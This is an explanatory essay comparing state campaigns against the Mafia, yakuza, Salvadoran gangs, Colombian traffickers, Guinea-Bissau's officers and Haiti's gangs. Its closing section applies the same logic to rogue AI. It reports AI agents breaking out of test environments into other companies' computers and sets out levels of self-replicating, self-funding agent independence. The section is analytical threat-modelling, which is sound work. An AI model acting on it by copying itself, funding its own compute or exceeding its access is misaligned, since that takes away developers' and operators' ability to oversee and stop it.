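The Mafia's hold on big-city industries was well known. *The Consigliere of Mafia Prosecutions*, NYU Law's profile of Jacobs, partly blames complicit or indifferent officials for letting it continue since the 1920s. Jacobs's book *Gotham Unbound* (1999) describes how New York broke that hold by combining criminal trials, civil suits and licensing. In the garment district, two Gambino brothers avoided prison in 1992 by paying $12 million and leaving the trucking business. Waste haulers had divided the city's shops and offices among themselves, so a customer unhappy with one hauler could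 not find another. After an undercover investigation, the city created an agency in 1996 that could refuse a license to any hauler with Mafia ties. National companies moved in, and prices fell sharply. The city also began licensing businesses at the Fulton Fish Market.

### Other causes of the Mafia's decline

Along with prosecution, changes in American society weakened the Mafia. Full members had to be of Italian descent, and the United States had sharply restricted Italian immigration in 1924. The grandchildren of immigrants moved to the suburbs and had better careers open to them. State lotteries and legal casinos took gambling customers. Unions shrank, and other groups took over much of the heroin trade. The old city political machines, which had protected many racketeers, lost power.

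The timing suggests that these changes were not enough. Jacobs (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Organized Crime in the United States*, places the height of the families' power in the 1970s and 1980s, half a century after mass immigration ended. They lost control of the Teamsters and the waste trade soon after the government targeted each. But assimilation helps explain why they did not regain their former power, even after the FBI moved many agents from organized crime to terrorism following the attacks of September 11, 2001. Prosecution removed more members, while social change left fewer capable recruits to replace them.

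### What remains of the American Mafia

In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 31 people over rigged poker games in Manhattan, Las Vegas and East Hampton. They also charged several people in a related case over betting on NBA games. The poker defendants included reputed members and associates of the Gambino, Genovese and Bonanno families. They allegedly used doctored card equipment and special tables to cheat players out of as much as $7 million.

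*Prosecutors in sprawling mob gambling case* (DeStefano, 2026) reported six guilty pleas by June, and *Angelo Ruggiero Jr., of Queens, Nicholas Minucci, of East Northport, plead guilty* (DeStefano, 2026) reported 15 by July 28. One was from Joseph Lanni, whom the FBI considers a Gambino captain. Ruggiero, whose father was a captain close to John Gotti, faces a likely sentence of about four years. Reputed Bonanno and Genovese members have so far refused to plead guilty, as has Chauncey Billups, a former NBA head coach. Their trial will begin in March 2027, according to Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*. The professional bettor Shane Hennen pleaded guilty in October 2026 in both the NBA betting case and a college basketball case, according to *Shane Hennen Pleads Guilty in Both the NCAA Point-Shaving and NBA Betting* (Tupikova, 2026).

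The charges show that at least three New York families still have members, ranks and a reputation that helps them collect gambling debts. But cheating card players is a much smaller business than taking a share of the city's large concrete contracts. Several families in smaller cities have disappeared, so elimination has happened if it means ending a particular group. But the illegal drug market continues, and so does organized crime in American cities, where other groups sell most of the drugs.

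### The yakuza's loss of legal standing

Belonging to a yakuza group has never been a crime in Japan. For most of the postwar period, the groups had offices with their names on the door, and members carried business cards. People hired them to collect debts, evict tenants or settle claims after traffic accidents. Many of these jobs were legal as long as nobody made an explicit threat, and members usually didn't need to make one because the yakuza's name was intimidating enough.

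A law passed in 1991 targeted this use of the name. It took effect in March 1992, according to Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023). Under the law, a prefecture's public safety commission can designate a group if it has a hierarchy, lets members use its name to make money, and has an unusually high share of members with criminal records. Members of a designated group may not use its name to demand protection fees, "donations" or other payments listed in the law. The authorities first order an offender to stop, and disobeying that order is a crime.

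By October 2011, every prefecture also had an ordinance aimed at the people who did business with yakuza. The ordinances bar companies from knowingly giving yakuza money or other benefits that support their activities, and the authorities can publish the names of companies that refuse to stop. Banks, landlords, insurers and phone companies now make customers declare that they are not gang members. Yakuza who admit their membership are refused accounts and leases, and they can be jailed for fraud if they lie. Nagano Prefectural Police's *暴力団の現状と対策* (2026) describes the arrest of a gang leader who hid his membership to play at a golf course that bans yakuza. Police also arrested gang officials who had hidden their membership from a life insurer.

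Police counted about 184,000 yakuza in 1963, including associates. The number had halved by the early 1990s, before the law could have had any effect, and was still over 80,000 in 2009. Since then it has fallen by about 9 percent a year. The latest count, at the end of 2025, was 17,600, of whom 9,400 were full members (Nippon.com, *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*). The largest group, the Yamaguchi-gumi, had 6,300 members and associates.

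Most of the fall since the early 1990s came after the ordinances, which suggests that losing bank accounts and leases hurt the yakuza more than the 1991 law did. Aging has also reduced their numbers. Japan has fewer young people than it once did, and those who might join dislike the strict hierarchy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Yakuza Members in Japan Drops Below 20,000 for Record Low*. The ordinances make recruitment harder still, because young people are less likely to join if membership makes it hard to rent an apartment.

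The remaining groups also fight less. Hyogo prefecture is lifting special restrictions it imposed during a war between the Yamaguchi-gumi and its splinter groups. The Tokyo Reporter's *‘Conflict’ status lifted for Yamaguchi-gumi as aging yakuza factions face rapid decline* (2026) reports that officials cited falling membership and a long lull in violence. The yakuza are still far from gone. Their numbers fell by 6.3 percent in 2025, and at that rate about 9,000 would remain in 2035.

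### The rise of tokuryū

Police statistics may exaggerate the decline, because members now have strong reasons to hide. The Star's *Yakuza forces hit new low, police data shows* (2025) notes that it is unclear how police compile the membership figures, and that police consider some yakuza activities increasingly opaque. Some yakuza lead *tokuryū*, loose groups that form for a fraud or robbery and then break up. Police made the name from the Japanese words for "anonymous" and "fluid".

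A tokuryū organizer typically advertises a "dark part-time job" on social media. One recruit collects cash from an elderly victim of a phone scam, another withdraws money from a bank, and they may not know who is giving the orders. Police therefore catch many recruits but few organizers. The Japan Times (2025) reports that only 1,011 of the 10,105 people arrested over tokuryū crimes in 2024 were ringleaders or gave instructions. Jiji Press' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025* reports that police took action against 12,178 people that year, about 40 percent of whom had applied for dark part-time jobs.

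Jiji Press' *Crimes in Japan Up 4.9 pct for 4th Year of Rise* (2026) reports that phone fraud, investment scams and romance scams cost victims a record 324.1 billion yen (about $2 billion) in 2025, 1.6 times the previous year's total. In Tokyo, a special police unit is having some success against tokuryū but still struggles to reach the people behind them (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Polizei erzielt Erfolge gegen Tokuryu-Gruppen trotz Problemen bei der Fahndung*).

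Much of the fraud committed by Japan's tokuryū groups, which are harder to see than the yakuza, would probably exist even if the yakuza were still strong. Online fraud has also grown in countries that never had yakuza, and Japan's phone scams were already common before 2011. But the yakuza are still involved in these newer groups. Police find former and current yakuza at the core of tokuryū groups. Adnkronos' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025* (2026) adds that traditional gangs are bringing some of these groups under their control. In Osaka, where yakuza membership has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000, officials warn of growing cooperation between the two (News On Japan's *Osaka Gang Membership Falls From 10,000 to 1,000*).

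A tokuryū group does not fully replace a yakuza group, because it has no neighborhood to rule and no lasting name that frightens shopkeepers. Many tokuryū groups are too short-lived to count as organized crime, if the term means lasting groups. Japan has come close to ending the yakuza's public role and some smaller syndicates, but it has not ended their markets. Illegal stimulants were still the most common reason for yakuza arrests in 2025.

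### El Salvador's mass arrests

Two gangs, MS-13 and 18th Street, ruled many of El Salvador's poor neighborhoods for decades. Both began in Los Angeles, and members deported from the United States helped spread them. Their money came mainly from extortion, with little from drugs. In March 2022, gangs killed 62 people within hours, according to ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides*. President Nayib Bukele asked the legislature for a state of exception, which began on March 27.

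Under the state of exception, police and soldiers could arrest people without a warrant and hold them for 15 days instead of 72 hours before taking them to a judge. Detainees lost the right to be told immediately why they were in custody and to have a lawyer from the start. The legislature approved the 55th extension in September 2026, by which time there had been more than 93,000 arrests, equal to about 1.5 percent of the population (La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026)). At the end of 2024, about 1.8 percent of Salvadorans and 3.3 percent of men were in prison, the highest rate in the world, according to Amnesty International's *“Security” Without Rights* (2026).

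Most figures in the table come from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*. The 2025 figure is from The Tico Times' *El Salvador Reports Record Low Homicide Rate Due To Gang Crackdown* (2026).

| Year | Homicides | Rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103.0 |
| 2018 | 3,346 | 50.4 |
| 2019 | 2,398 | 35.8 |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 496 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 |
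| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |

El Salvador's government counted 61 homicides in 2026 up to mid-November, 9 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Parada, 2026, *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026*). Across Latin America and the Caribbean, the median homicide rate in 2024 was about 20 per 100,000 people (Cavalari, Manjarrés and Newton, 2025, *InSight Crime's 2024 Homicide Round-Up*).

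El Salvador's homicide rate had fallen by more than four-fifths before the crackdown, so mass arrests can't explain the whole decline since 2015. It then fell 93 percent in four years, which is hard to attribute to the earlier trend alone. The official count leaves out suspected gang members killed in clashes with security forces, bodies in mass graves and deaths in prison. Adding every death in custody that rights groups have recorded would raise the rate by about 2 per 100,000, to roughly 3 in 2025, still far below the 2021 rate.

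The gangs also lost their hold on neighborhoods. El Faro, a Salvadoran news site very critical of Bukele, reported in early 2023 that the gangs no longer existed as the country had known them. Of the three cases, this is the closest to elimination, but the gangs' leaders are still alive and MS-13 still operates abroad. The government has never ended the state of exception, so nobody knows whether ordinary policing could keep the gangs from re-forming.

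El Salvador seems to have passed the removal threshold, beyond which a group loses members faster than it can recruit. Police in most countries can't arrest members that quickly because they need evidence against each suspect, but under El Salvador's state of exception, a tattoo or an anonymous tip could be enough. The state also isolated gang leaders in prison, which kept them from profiting from mass arrests as California's prison gangs had done.

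### Deaths, detainees and earlier deals

Most of the people arrested have not had a trial. La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos* gives the attorney general's October 2026 count as slightly more than 10,500 convictions and 244 acquittals. Prosecutors won about 98 percent of verdicts, often in mass hearings. In August 2025, the legislature extended the limit on detention before trial to five years (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026; El Salvador*). At least 14 people have received life sentences under an April 2026 reform (Rivera, 2026, *Los rostros de las primeras condenas a cadena perpetua en El Salvador*).

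Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 people, whom officials call a "margin of error". The rights group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario believes that a third of all detainees are innocent, which would be about 31,000 people. The group had counted 554 deaths in custody by August 2026 and said that 94 percent of the dead had no gang ties (Buitrago (2026), in *Régimen de excepción de Bukele*). The Tico Times (2026) reports that, according to the group's analysis of the first 500 deaths, nearly a third resulted from a lack of medical care and 30 percent involved violence. Such counts are hard to verify because the authorities rarely investigate.

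Amnesty International also documented torture and concluded that the abuses could amount to crimes against humanity. In March 2026, a panel of international jurists found reasonable grounds to believe that such crimes were taking place under a policy known at the highest levels of government (DPLF's *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026)). The panel counted 540 forced disappearances. The deputy foreign minister, Adriana Mira, denied that there were any (The Tico Times (2026)).

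Bukele's main defense is that the gangs violated far more people's rights. He has said that human rights organizations evidently don't count "not being killed, raped, or assaulted" as a human right, according to the pro-government site El Salvador in English (2025). Many Salvadorans agree, and *Amnesty warns of 'crimes against humanity' in El Salvador jails* notes that he is one of the most popular leaders in Latin America. His argument is strong against anyone who ignores life under the gangs, but it doesn't explain why the state needs to deny a suspect a lawyer or medical care more than four years after the emergency began. In October 2026, Bukele said he was considering early release for about 5,000 "occasional" gang collaborators. Rights groups replied that gangs had forced many such people to help, and that courts should decide who goes free.

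The government's account also leaves out its dealings with the gangs. In December 2021, the US Treasury sanctioned two senior Salvadoran officials, including the head of prisons. It accused them of negotiating a secret truce in which gang leaders received money and privileges in return for political support and fewer killings. El Faro had published prison records of such meetings in 2020. It later released recordings in which one of the two officials apparently linked the killings of March 2022 to the collapse of the deal. Bukele denies making any pact. If there was one, part of the decline in killings between 2019 and 2021 depended on a truce that the gangs could end at will, and the crackdown began when they ended it.

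### Why copies have done worse

Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, declared an "internal armed conflict" with the gangs in January 2024 and sent soldiers into streets and prisons. The homicide rate fell from 44.5 per 100,000 in 2023 to 38.8 in 2024, according to El Salvador Info's *2024 Latin America Homicide Rate*, but killings reached a record in 2025. Honduras declared a state of exception in December 2022. Its homicide rate fell to about 25 per 100,000 in 2024, but gangs kept collecting extortion payments.

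Neither country arrested people on El Salvador's scale. To detain the same share of its population, Ecuador would have to lock up about 270,000 people, many times more than its prisons hold. Gangs had also been running several of those prisons, so more arrests could supply them with recruits. Ecuador's constitutional court struck down some of Noboa's emergency decrees, whereas Bukele's allies had replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges and attorney general in 2021.

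The gangs also differ. Ecuador's gangs move cocaine through Pacific ports for foreign traffickers. The money pays for weapons and bribes, and it gives newcomers a reason to replace those arrested. El Salvador's gangs were poor, tied to particular streets and often recognizable by their tattoos. These explanations fit the cases, but two prominent imitators are too few to show how much each one matters. A country could copy El Salvador's arrests and still fail because its gangs have better sources of income.

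### What the campaigns share and what they cost

All three governments punished ties to the group as well as individual crimes. American prosecutors used a Mafia family's structure as evidence, Japanese banks refused yakuza as customers, and Salvadoran police arrested people for suspected membership. These measures require knowing who belongs to the group. Mafia initiations, yakuza business cards and gang tattoos helped members earn respect or fear, but later helped the state identify those members. Tokuryū recruits have no comparable marks of membership.

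None of these groups got most of its income from the international cocaine trade, and the American Mafia and the yakuza were already having trouble attracting young people. El Salvador's gangs still had plenty of potential recruits, which may be why the government had to arrest so many people to defeat them. A government facing a rich cartel with willing recruits would have neither advantage.

The American campaign was slow, and killers such as Salvatore Gravano got out of prison early in return for testimony. Private plaintiffs also used RICO to threaten ordinary businesses with triple damages. But defendants had lawyers and jury trials, and courts could overturn mistakes. Japan spent relatively little public money because companies did much of the checking. Its exclusion rules apply to people who have committed no new crime, and many contracts extend them to anyone who left a gang within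 the past five years. Former members without bank accounts have trouble getting paid for honest work, which may push some toward tokuryū.

El Salvador had about 1,000 fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2021, though some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. But tens of thousands of people are in prison without a verdict, and the courts can no longer restrain the president. The legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. El Salvador broke the gangs' hold on its neighborhoods in about one year, while the United States took about two decades to break the Mafia's hold on the main industries it controlled. American prosecutors spent much of the extra time proving who had committed which crimes.

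## When criminal power exceeds the state's

Criminal power exceeds the state's when the state's response no longer reduces it. Suppose police officers know where a drug boss lives but do not arrest him. If the government called off the arrest because he threatened to bomb the capital, he is coercing the state. If the officers' commander protects him for a share of the cocaine money, he has captured part of the state. If the police can't reach his house because his gunmen control the neighborhood and tax its residents, he has replaced the state there. Colombia is the best-known modern case of coercion, Guinea-Bissau of capture and Haiti of replacement, although the three overlap.

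### Colombia's war over extradition

Colombia and the United States signed an extradition treaty in 1979. Pablo Escobar and his partners could bribe or frighten Colombian judges, and they expected to be able to run their business from a Colombian prison, but they had little hope of doing either in the United States. They called themselves the Extraditables and declared that they preferred a grave in Colombia to a prison in the United States.

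At first their violence backfired. President Belisario Betancur had refused to extradite Colombians, but he changed his mind after gunmen killed his justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, in April 1984. Over the next few years, the traffickers' gunmen killed judges, a newspaper editor and the attorney general. In December 1986 the Supreme Court, whose members had received death threats, struck down the law approving the extradition treaty because a stand-in for the president had signed it.

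After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán in August 1989, President Virgilio Barco restored extradition by emergency decree, and the traffickers declared war on the government. On November 27, a bomb destroyed Avianca Flight 203 soon after it left Bogotá, killing all 107 people on board and three on the ground. The bombers wanted to kill César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as a candidate, but he wasn't on the plane. Nine days later, a truck bomb outside the headquarters of the DAS, Colombia's intelligence service, killed dozens of people.

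Gaviria won the election and offered shorter sentences and protection from extradition to traffickers who surrendered and confessed. Escobar held out for better terms and had several prominent journalists kidnapped. On June 19, 1991, the assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of native-born Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day. He moved into La Catedral, a prison built to his wishes on a hillside he had picked, with guards he had helped choose. He continued to run his business from there.

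Escobar had therefore won the legal change he wanted most and a sentence on his own terms. It is harder to say how much violence contributed. Some delegates opposed extradition on nationalist grounds, and traffickers also offered bribes. But a former justice minister who had supported extradition was murdered seven weeks before the vote, and many Colombians would have accepted almost anything to stop the bombings. Individual murders had twice led presidents to extradite traffickers, but years of terror combined with a credible promise to end it seem to have worked.

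Escobar's victory also weakened his alliances. The extradition ban protected every trafficker, so after 1991 the others had little reason to support a man whose wars brought the police down on all of them. He still demanded money from his partners, and in mid-1992 he had two of them, Fernando Galeano and Gerardo Moncada, killed. Some of their surviving associates joined the vigilantes of Los Pepes, which the Cali cartel helped fund. Rival traffickers now wanted Escobar gone, as did the Colombian police and the American government. The murders also led the government to order his move to a real prison, which prompted his escape and the manhunt that finished the Medellín cartel.

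Colombia kept its army, its tax revenue and most of its territory throughout this war, and the traffickers forced it to give way mainly on one law. They also used methods besides coercion. In 2016 the Supreme Court convicted Miguel Maza Márquez, who had led the DAS in 1989, of helping Galán's killers by weakening the candidate's security. Maza himself had been the target of the DAS bombing.

### Guinea-Bissau's officers and the cocaine trade

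Guinea-Bissau is a West African country of about two million people, with dozens of islands that its navy can barely patrol. Around 2005, Latin American traffickers began shipping large amounts of cocaine through the country to Europe. They needed airstrips, storage and safe passage, and military officers could sell them all three. In 2006 the police seized 674 kilos of cocaine, which then disappeared from a treasury vault. In 2007 the police seized another 635 kilos and detained two soldiers, but the army soon got them released.

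The police had little chance of arresting senior officers, so the United States tried to arrest them itself. Its Treasury named José Américo Bubo Na Tchuto, a former head of the navy, as a drug kingpin in 2010. Informants for the DEA then posed as traffickers and, according to prosecutors, he offered to bring in their cocaine for $1 million a ton, or $1,000 a kilo, which was less than the cocaine itself cost in Colombia. In April 2013, DEA agents lured him onto a boat in international waters and arrested him. He pleaded guilty and got four years in prison. Prosecutors also charged the army chief, António Indjai, but he stayed in Guinea-Bissau and the United States has never caught him.

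Indjai had led a coup in 2012. In 2009 a bomb had killed the army chief, Batista Tagme Na Waie, and hours later soldiers killed President João Bernardo Vieira. Many foreign officials and journalists saw these events as fights over cocaine money and called the country a narco-state. The charges against Indjai support this view, since American prosecutors believed the leader of a coup was in the drug business.

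But Guinea-Bissau's army had also overthrown governments in 1980, 1999 and 2003, before the cocaine boom. At the time of the 2012 coup, it had other grievances, including planned cuts to its size and the presence of Angolan troops. Cape Verde, which shared a ruling party with Guinea-Bissau until 1980, is also on the cocaine route. Police there found more than nine tons on a single ship in 2019, yet the country has never had a successful coup. The comparison is imperfect because Cape Verde is richer and its army has never dominated politics, but it is strong evidence that cocaine isn't enough to cause coups.

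Instability can also attract traffickers, the reverse of the usual explanation. Prosecutors said that Na Tchuto told the informants it was a good time for their deal because the 2012 coup had left the government weak. The criminologist Mark Shaw, who studied the trade from 1998 to 2014, described a network of politicians and officers who sold protection to traffickers, rather than a criminal organization that ran the state. In the most convincing account, which combines these views, the army was already used to taking power by force, and cocaine made holding power more lucrative.

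The latest coup took place on November 26, 2025, three days after a general election. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that soldiers ousted President Umaro Sissoco Embaló before officials could announce the results. Both he and his main opponent had claimed victory. The officers said they had stopped a plot involving a drug lord. Critics, including Senegal's prime minister, suspected that Embaló had arranged the coup to avoid losing. Neither story is proven, and each side in Guinea-Bissau's disputes now has an interest in linking the other to drugs.

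On the first anniversary of the coup, Guinea-Bissau's transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, postponed the next elections until November 2028. Cocaine was still passing through the country shortly before he took power. In September 2024 police found 2.6 tons on a plane from Venezuela, and a court later convicted five foreigners. The case shows that the police can act against foreign smugglers, but it is less clear that they could act against a general while generals govern the country.

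### How Haiti's politicians lost control of the gangs

Haitian politicians have used armed groups for decades. International Crisis Group's *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025), a study based on more than 300 interviews, begins with François Duvalier, who won the 1957 presidential election with the help of hired thugs. He turned them into a militia, the Tonton Macoutes, that soon outnumbered the army. In the late 1990s, the party of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide supported small armed groups in the slums, and other parties later did the same. These groups brought out voters or wrecked polling stations. In return, politicians gave the groups' neighborhoods generators and their members minor government jobs, and later money and guns. Businessmen hired the groups to guard their companies or sabotage competitors.

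UN peacekeepers began a campaign against Haiti's gangs in 2007 and had some success in containing them. The peacekeepers left in 2017, after hundreds of allegations of sexual abuse and a cholera epidemic that started at one of their bases. Many Haitians were glad to see them go, but the police were too few and too corrupt to take their place.

Some officials then encouraged the gangs to unite, believing that disarmament would be easier to negotiate with a single command. In June 2020, nine gangs formed an alliance called the G9 and attacked those that refused to join. Their rivals formed the Gpèp. In July 2021, gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse, and politicians fought over who should succeed him. UNODC's *Letter dated 14 January 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) estimates that criminal groups exploited this power vacuum to seize 80 to 90 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

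The two alliances fought each other for years. They united largely because of the prospect of foreign intervention. Kenya offered in August 2023 to lead a security mission, and within weeks the gangs announced a common front called Viv Ansanm ("Live Together"). It soon broke down, but their leaders kept talking. In late February 2024, while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was on his way to Nairobi to complete the agreement, the gangs jointly attacked the airport, prisons and police stations. More than 4,600 prisoners escaped, and attackers looted or burned at least 22 police facilities. Henry could not get back into the country and resigned.

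The first Kenyan police arrived only in June 2024, ten months after the offer, so Haiti's gangs had a long warning and nobody nearby who could stop them. Rio de Janeiro's government had also announced its occupations of favelas in advance, but it had thousands of police and soldiers ready to move in, and traffickers there mostly hid or left.

### What the gangs took over

Gangs in Haiti now collect taxes in much of the capital and on the roads out of it. Crisis Group reports that they charge $1,500 a month for each truck on certain roads, plus $190 for every trip from the area's ports. Haiti's finance minister estimates that they make another $60 to $75 million a year from cargo that enters from the Dominican Republic. That equals 2 to 3 percent of the national budget. In at least four of the capital's largest cemeteries, families now pay a gang instead of the state for permission to bury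 their dead.

They provide much less in return than Medellín's combos. More than 1,600 schools are closed, and gangs occupy a quarter of them. Most of the gangs' victims are poor, although Viv Ansanm's spokesman, a former policeman called Jimmy Chérizier, presents the gangs as defenders of the poor. The gangs have mainly taken over the state's power to tax and punish, while many of its services have stopped.

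Money and territory also made the gangs independent of their former patrons. The Miami Herald's *Killing Haiti gang members is short-term solution; groups must be dismantled* quotes Crisis Group as saying that they went from "tools in the hands of the most powerful to overlords of the country". The gangs now sell their help to the highest bidder or pursue their own aims, which include a general amnesty and friends in the next government. If they achieved those aims, Haiti would also be a case of state capture.

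The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026) reports the newest UN count, which is 4,595 people killed and 2,050 injured from January through October 2026, or about 460 deaths a month. UNODC's figures for earlier years work out to about 467 deaths a month in 2024 and 487 a month in the first nine months of 2025, so the killing has continued at nearly the same pace for three years.

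But these deaths are no longer a good measure of what the gangs do. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a November article on a UN human rights report, attributes more than half of the deaths and injuries between July and September to security force operations, some of which used drones. More than 16 percent of the people killed or injured in these operations had no connection to gangs. The UN also documented 44 cases of actual or attempted extrajudicial execution by police, up from 14 in the previous quarter. In August, at least 32 boys whom a gang had forced to join died fighting the security forces.

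Displacement figures show more directly how many people can't live safely at home. A July United Nations report (2026) counted 1.47 million displaced people, or 12 percent of the population, and by October there were close to 1.5 million. Nearly 166,000 people had returned by May, 89 percent more than in December, but the UN considers most of these returns fragile.

### Six forces against the gangs

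The Kenyan-led mission never had enough people or money. The gangs held back when it arrived, then resumed their attacks in October 2024, once they could see how weak it was. In September 2025 the UN Security Council replaced it with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people, which began patrols in June 2026. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), an October article on a Security Council briefing, puts the new force's strength at 1,563, less than a third of the authorized number.

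On October 18, gangs attacked an armored vehicle carrying Salvadoran soldiers from the force, and four of them went missing. ABC News' *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs* (2026) reports that President Nayib Bukele responded by sending some 2,500 troops of his own. In November, those troops attacked the homes of two of the most powerful gang leaders but killed neither. On November 19, Haitian police and contractors from Vectus Global, a company founded by the American Erik Prince, began the first major operation in five years to retake Martissant, a district on the main road to the south. Police said at least 34 suspected gang members died.

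The government has reported more gains since then. Jamaica Observer's *Haiti PM says security forces reclaim gang stronghold* (2026) appeared on December 1, and two days later Prensa Latina's *Haitian operations strike gangs in the capital* (2026) reported continuing operations in Carrefour, west of the center. It is too early to tell whether these gains will last. Security forces drove gangs out of the Bel Air and La Saline neighborhoods earlier in 2026, but the gangs gradually came back. The government has also indefinitely postponed the elections planned for December 13. Haiti last held national elections in 2016.

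A shortage of police helps explain why territory is so hard to hold. Experts told Crisis Group in 2025 that Viv Ansanm had between 12,000 and 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed. Haiti has 9,000 to 10,000 active police officers for more than 11 million people, or less than one per 1,000 residents, compared with 3.6 in Medellín in 2017. The Salvadorans and the Gang Suppression Force bring the total to about 14,000, but most of the police have other duties and can't stay to guard a neighborhood after a raid.

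These forces also have different commanders. *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026) reposts a Haitian Times article that lists six forces: the police, the army, an armed brigade that guards protected areas, the Gang Suppression Force, the Salvadorans, and a task force of the prime minister's office that works with Prince's contractors. Haiti also has vigilante groups and about 100 private security companies with 75,000 to 90,000 employees. Private guards far outnumber police, and some of the companies' guns end up with gangs.

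### Why some poor states are not overrun

Haiti's security forces are small and divided, while its gangs have outside revenue, powerful sponsors and an easy supply of weapons. Most of the gangs' guns come from the United States, often through Florida and the Dominican Republic. When authorities seize a large shipment on one route, smugglers switch to another.

Colombia and Guinea-Bissau had only some of these conditions. Colombia's security forces were large, but they couldn't protect the individual judges and ministers Escobar threatened. In Guinea-Bissau, the army was too strong for the civilian government to control, so traffickers only had to make a deal with the army. Weak security forces matter most when a gang replaces the state, because a gang can hold territory only if no stronger force comes to take it.

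Nicaragua shows that poverty, drug money and guns are not enough for gangs to replace a state. It is one of the poorest countries in the Americas, it lies on the cocaine route between Colombia and Mexico, and a civil war in the 1980s left it with many guns. Yet its homicide rate in 2012 was about 11 per 100,000 people, while neighboring Honduras's was above 80. No gang alliance has taken over its capital. Its police and army came out of the Sandinista revolution of 1979, with a clear chain of command and a presence in most of the country.

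Nicaragua's rulers have also used armed civilians. In 2018, masked gunmen helped the police crush protests in which more than 300 people died. Unlike Haiti's gangs, these gunmen did not become independent, presumably because the police and army remained much stronger. In Haiti, Duvalier also kept control of the Tonton Macoutes. Arming a gang seems most dangerous when the sponsor has no stronger force and the gang can raise its own money.

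This is only one comparison, and Nicaragua differs in other ways. Fewer of its emigrants went to Los Angeles, so the United States deported fewer gang members to Nicaragua than to Honduras or El Salvador. Its government is a dictatorship that controls the crime statistics, and some officials may protect traffickers. Nicaragua avoided Haiti's fate, but it is a poor model for other states.

### Restoring the ceiling

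A state that loses control of territory also loses some of its ability to win it back. When gangs in Haiti burned police stations, they reduced the number of criminals the police could arrest. In the earlier illustration, halving the number of members the police can remove each year would lower the threshold for runaway growth from about 69,000 members to 30,000. Lost tax revenue and closed courts make recovery even harder.

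Colombia recovered mostly through its own police, who killed Escobar, but American intelligence and training helped them. American pressure also helped bring back extradition in 1997. Guinea-Bissau could not arrest Na Tchuto, and troops from its West African neighbors have not solved its underlying problem. They were there to support stability when the army seized power in 2025.

The Solomon Islands had more success. By 2003, militias there were extorting money from the national treasury, and the government invited in an Australian-led force of about 2,200 soldiers and police, or about one for every 200 residents. The force collected thousands of guns, helped jail militia leaders and rebuild the police, and stayed until 2017. At full strength, Haiti's Gang Suppression Force would have about one member for every 2,000 residents. In October it had one for every 7,000. Haiti's gangs are also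 richer and better armed than the Solomon militias were.

Crisis Group thinks force alone is unlikely to remove the gangs. It recommends using military gains to negotiate their demobilization, with lighter punishment for members who disarm but no general amnesty. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé rejects negotiations, and most Haitians oppose them. Their objection is strong, since Colombia's bargain with Escobar gave him a comfortable base for more murders. But Escobar had kept his gunmen and money, while Crisis Group wants talks only once the state has the upper hand. Even then, Haiti would need enough police to protect those who disarm and stop others from taking their place.

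Until Haiti has enough forces of its own, it depends on foreign governments with other priorities. The Security Council took more than a year to get 1,563 people to Haiti, while Bukele sent 2,500 within weeks of his own soldiers' disappearance. This suggests that foreign governments have the troops to help Haiti but usually lack a strong enough reason to send them. Foreign troops also leave eventually, as the peacekeepers did in 2017. Rescue is still possible because Haiti's gangs control only part of one small country, and much stronger states are beyond their reach.

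## Whether rogue AI systems could persist as an underworld

A criminal group dies out when the state removes its members faster than the group can recruit new ones. Similarly, a population of rogue AIs, which act outside the control of their developers and operators, would last only if it could obtain its own computing power and copy itself faster than people could delete the copies. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of test environments and into other companies' computers, but no population of rogue AIs was known to have sustained itself.

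### Replication and self-sovereign agents

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the software that runs them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests whether the copy can copy itself, because a population can't grow otherwise.

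An agent could also last by paying its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that gets the resources it needs to keep running and acts without ongoing human participation. Such an agent must work without supervision, earn and spend money, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change.

Such an agent need not be rogue. Suppose a programmer releases an agent that writes blog posts, collects the income in a cryptocurrency wallet and rents its own servers. If the programmer loses interest and the agent keeps running, it is self-sovereign but still does what its developer intended. Now suppose an agent hacks another company during a test, on computers its developer pays for. It is acting without authorization, but it is not self-sovereign, because the developer can end it by stopping the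 test.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks | A sponsor can stop it or withdraw its accounts |
| 2 | Earn as much as it spends | It depends on one host or account |
| 3 | Start copies on new machines | Authorities may remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code | No single administrator can stop it |

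An agent reaches the second level when

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

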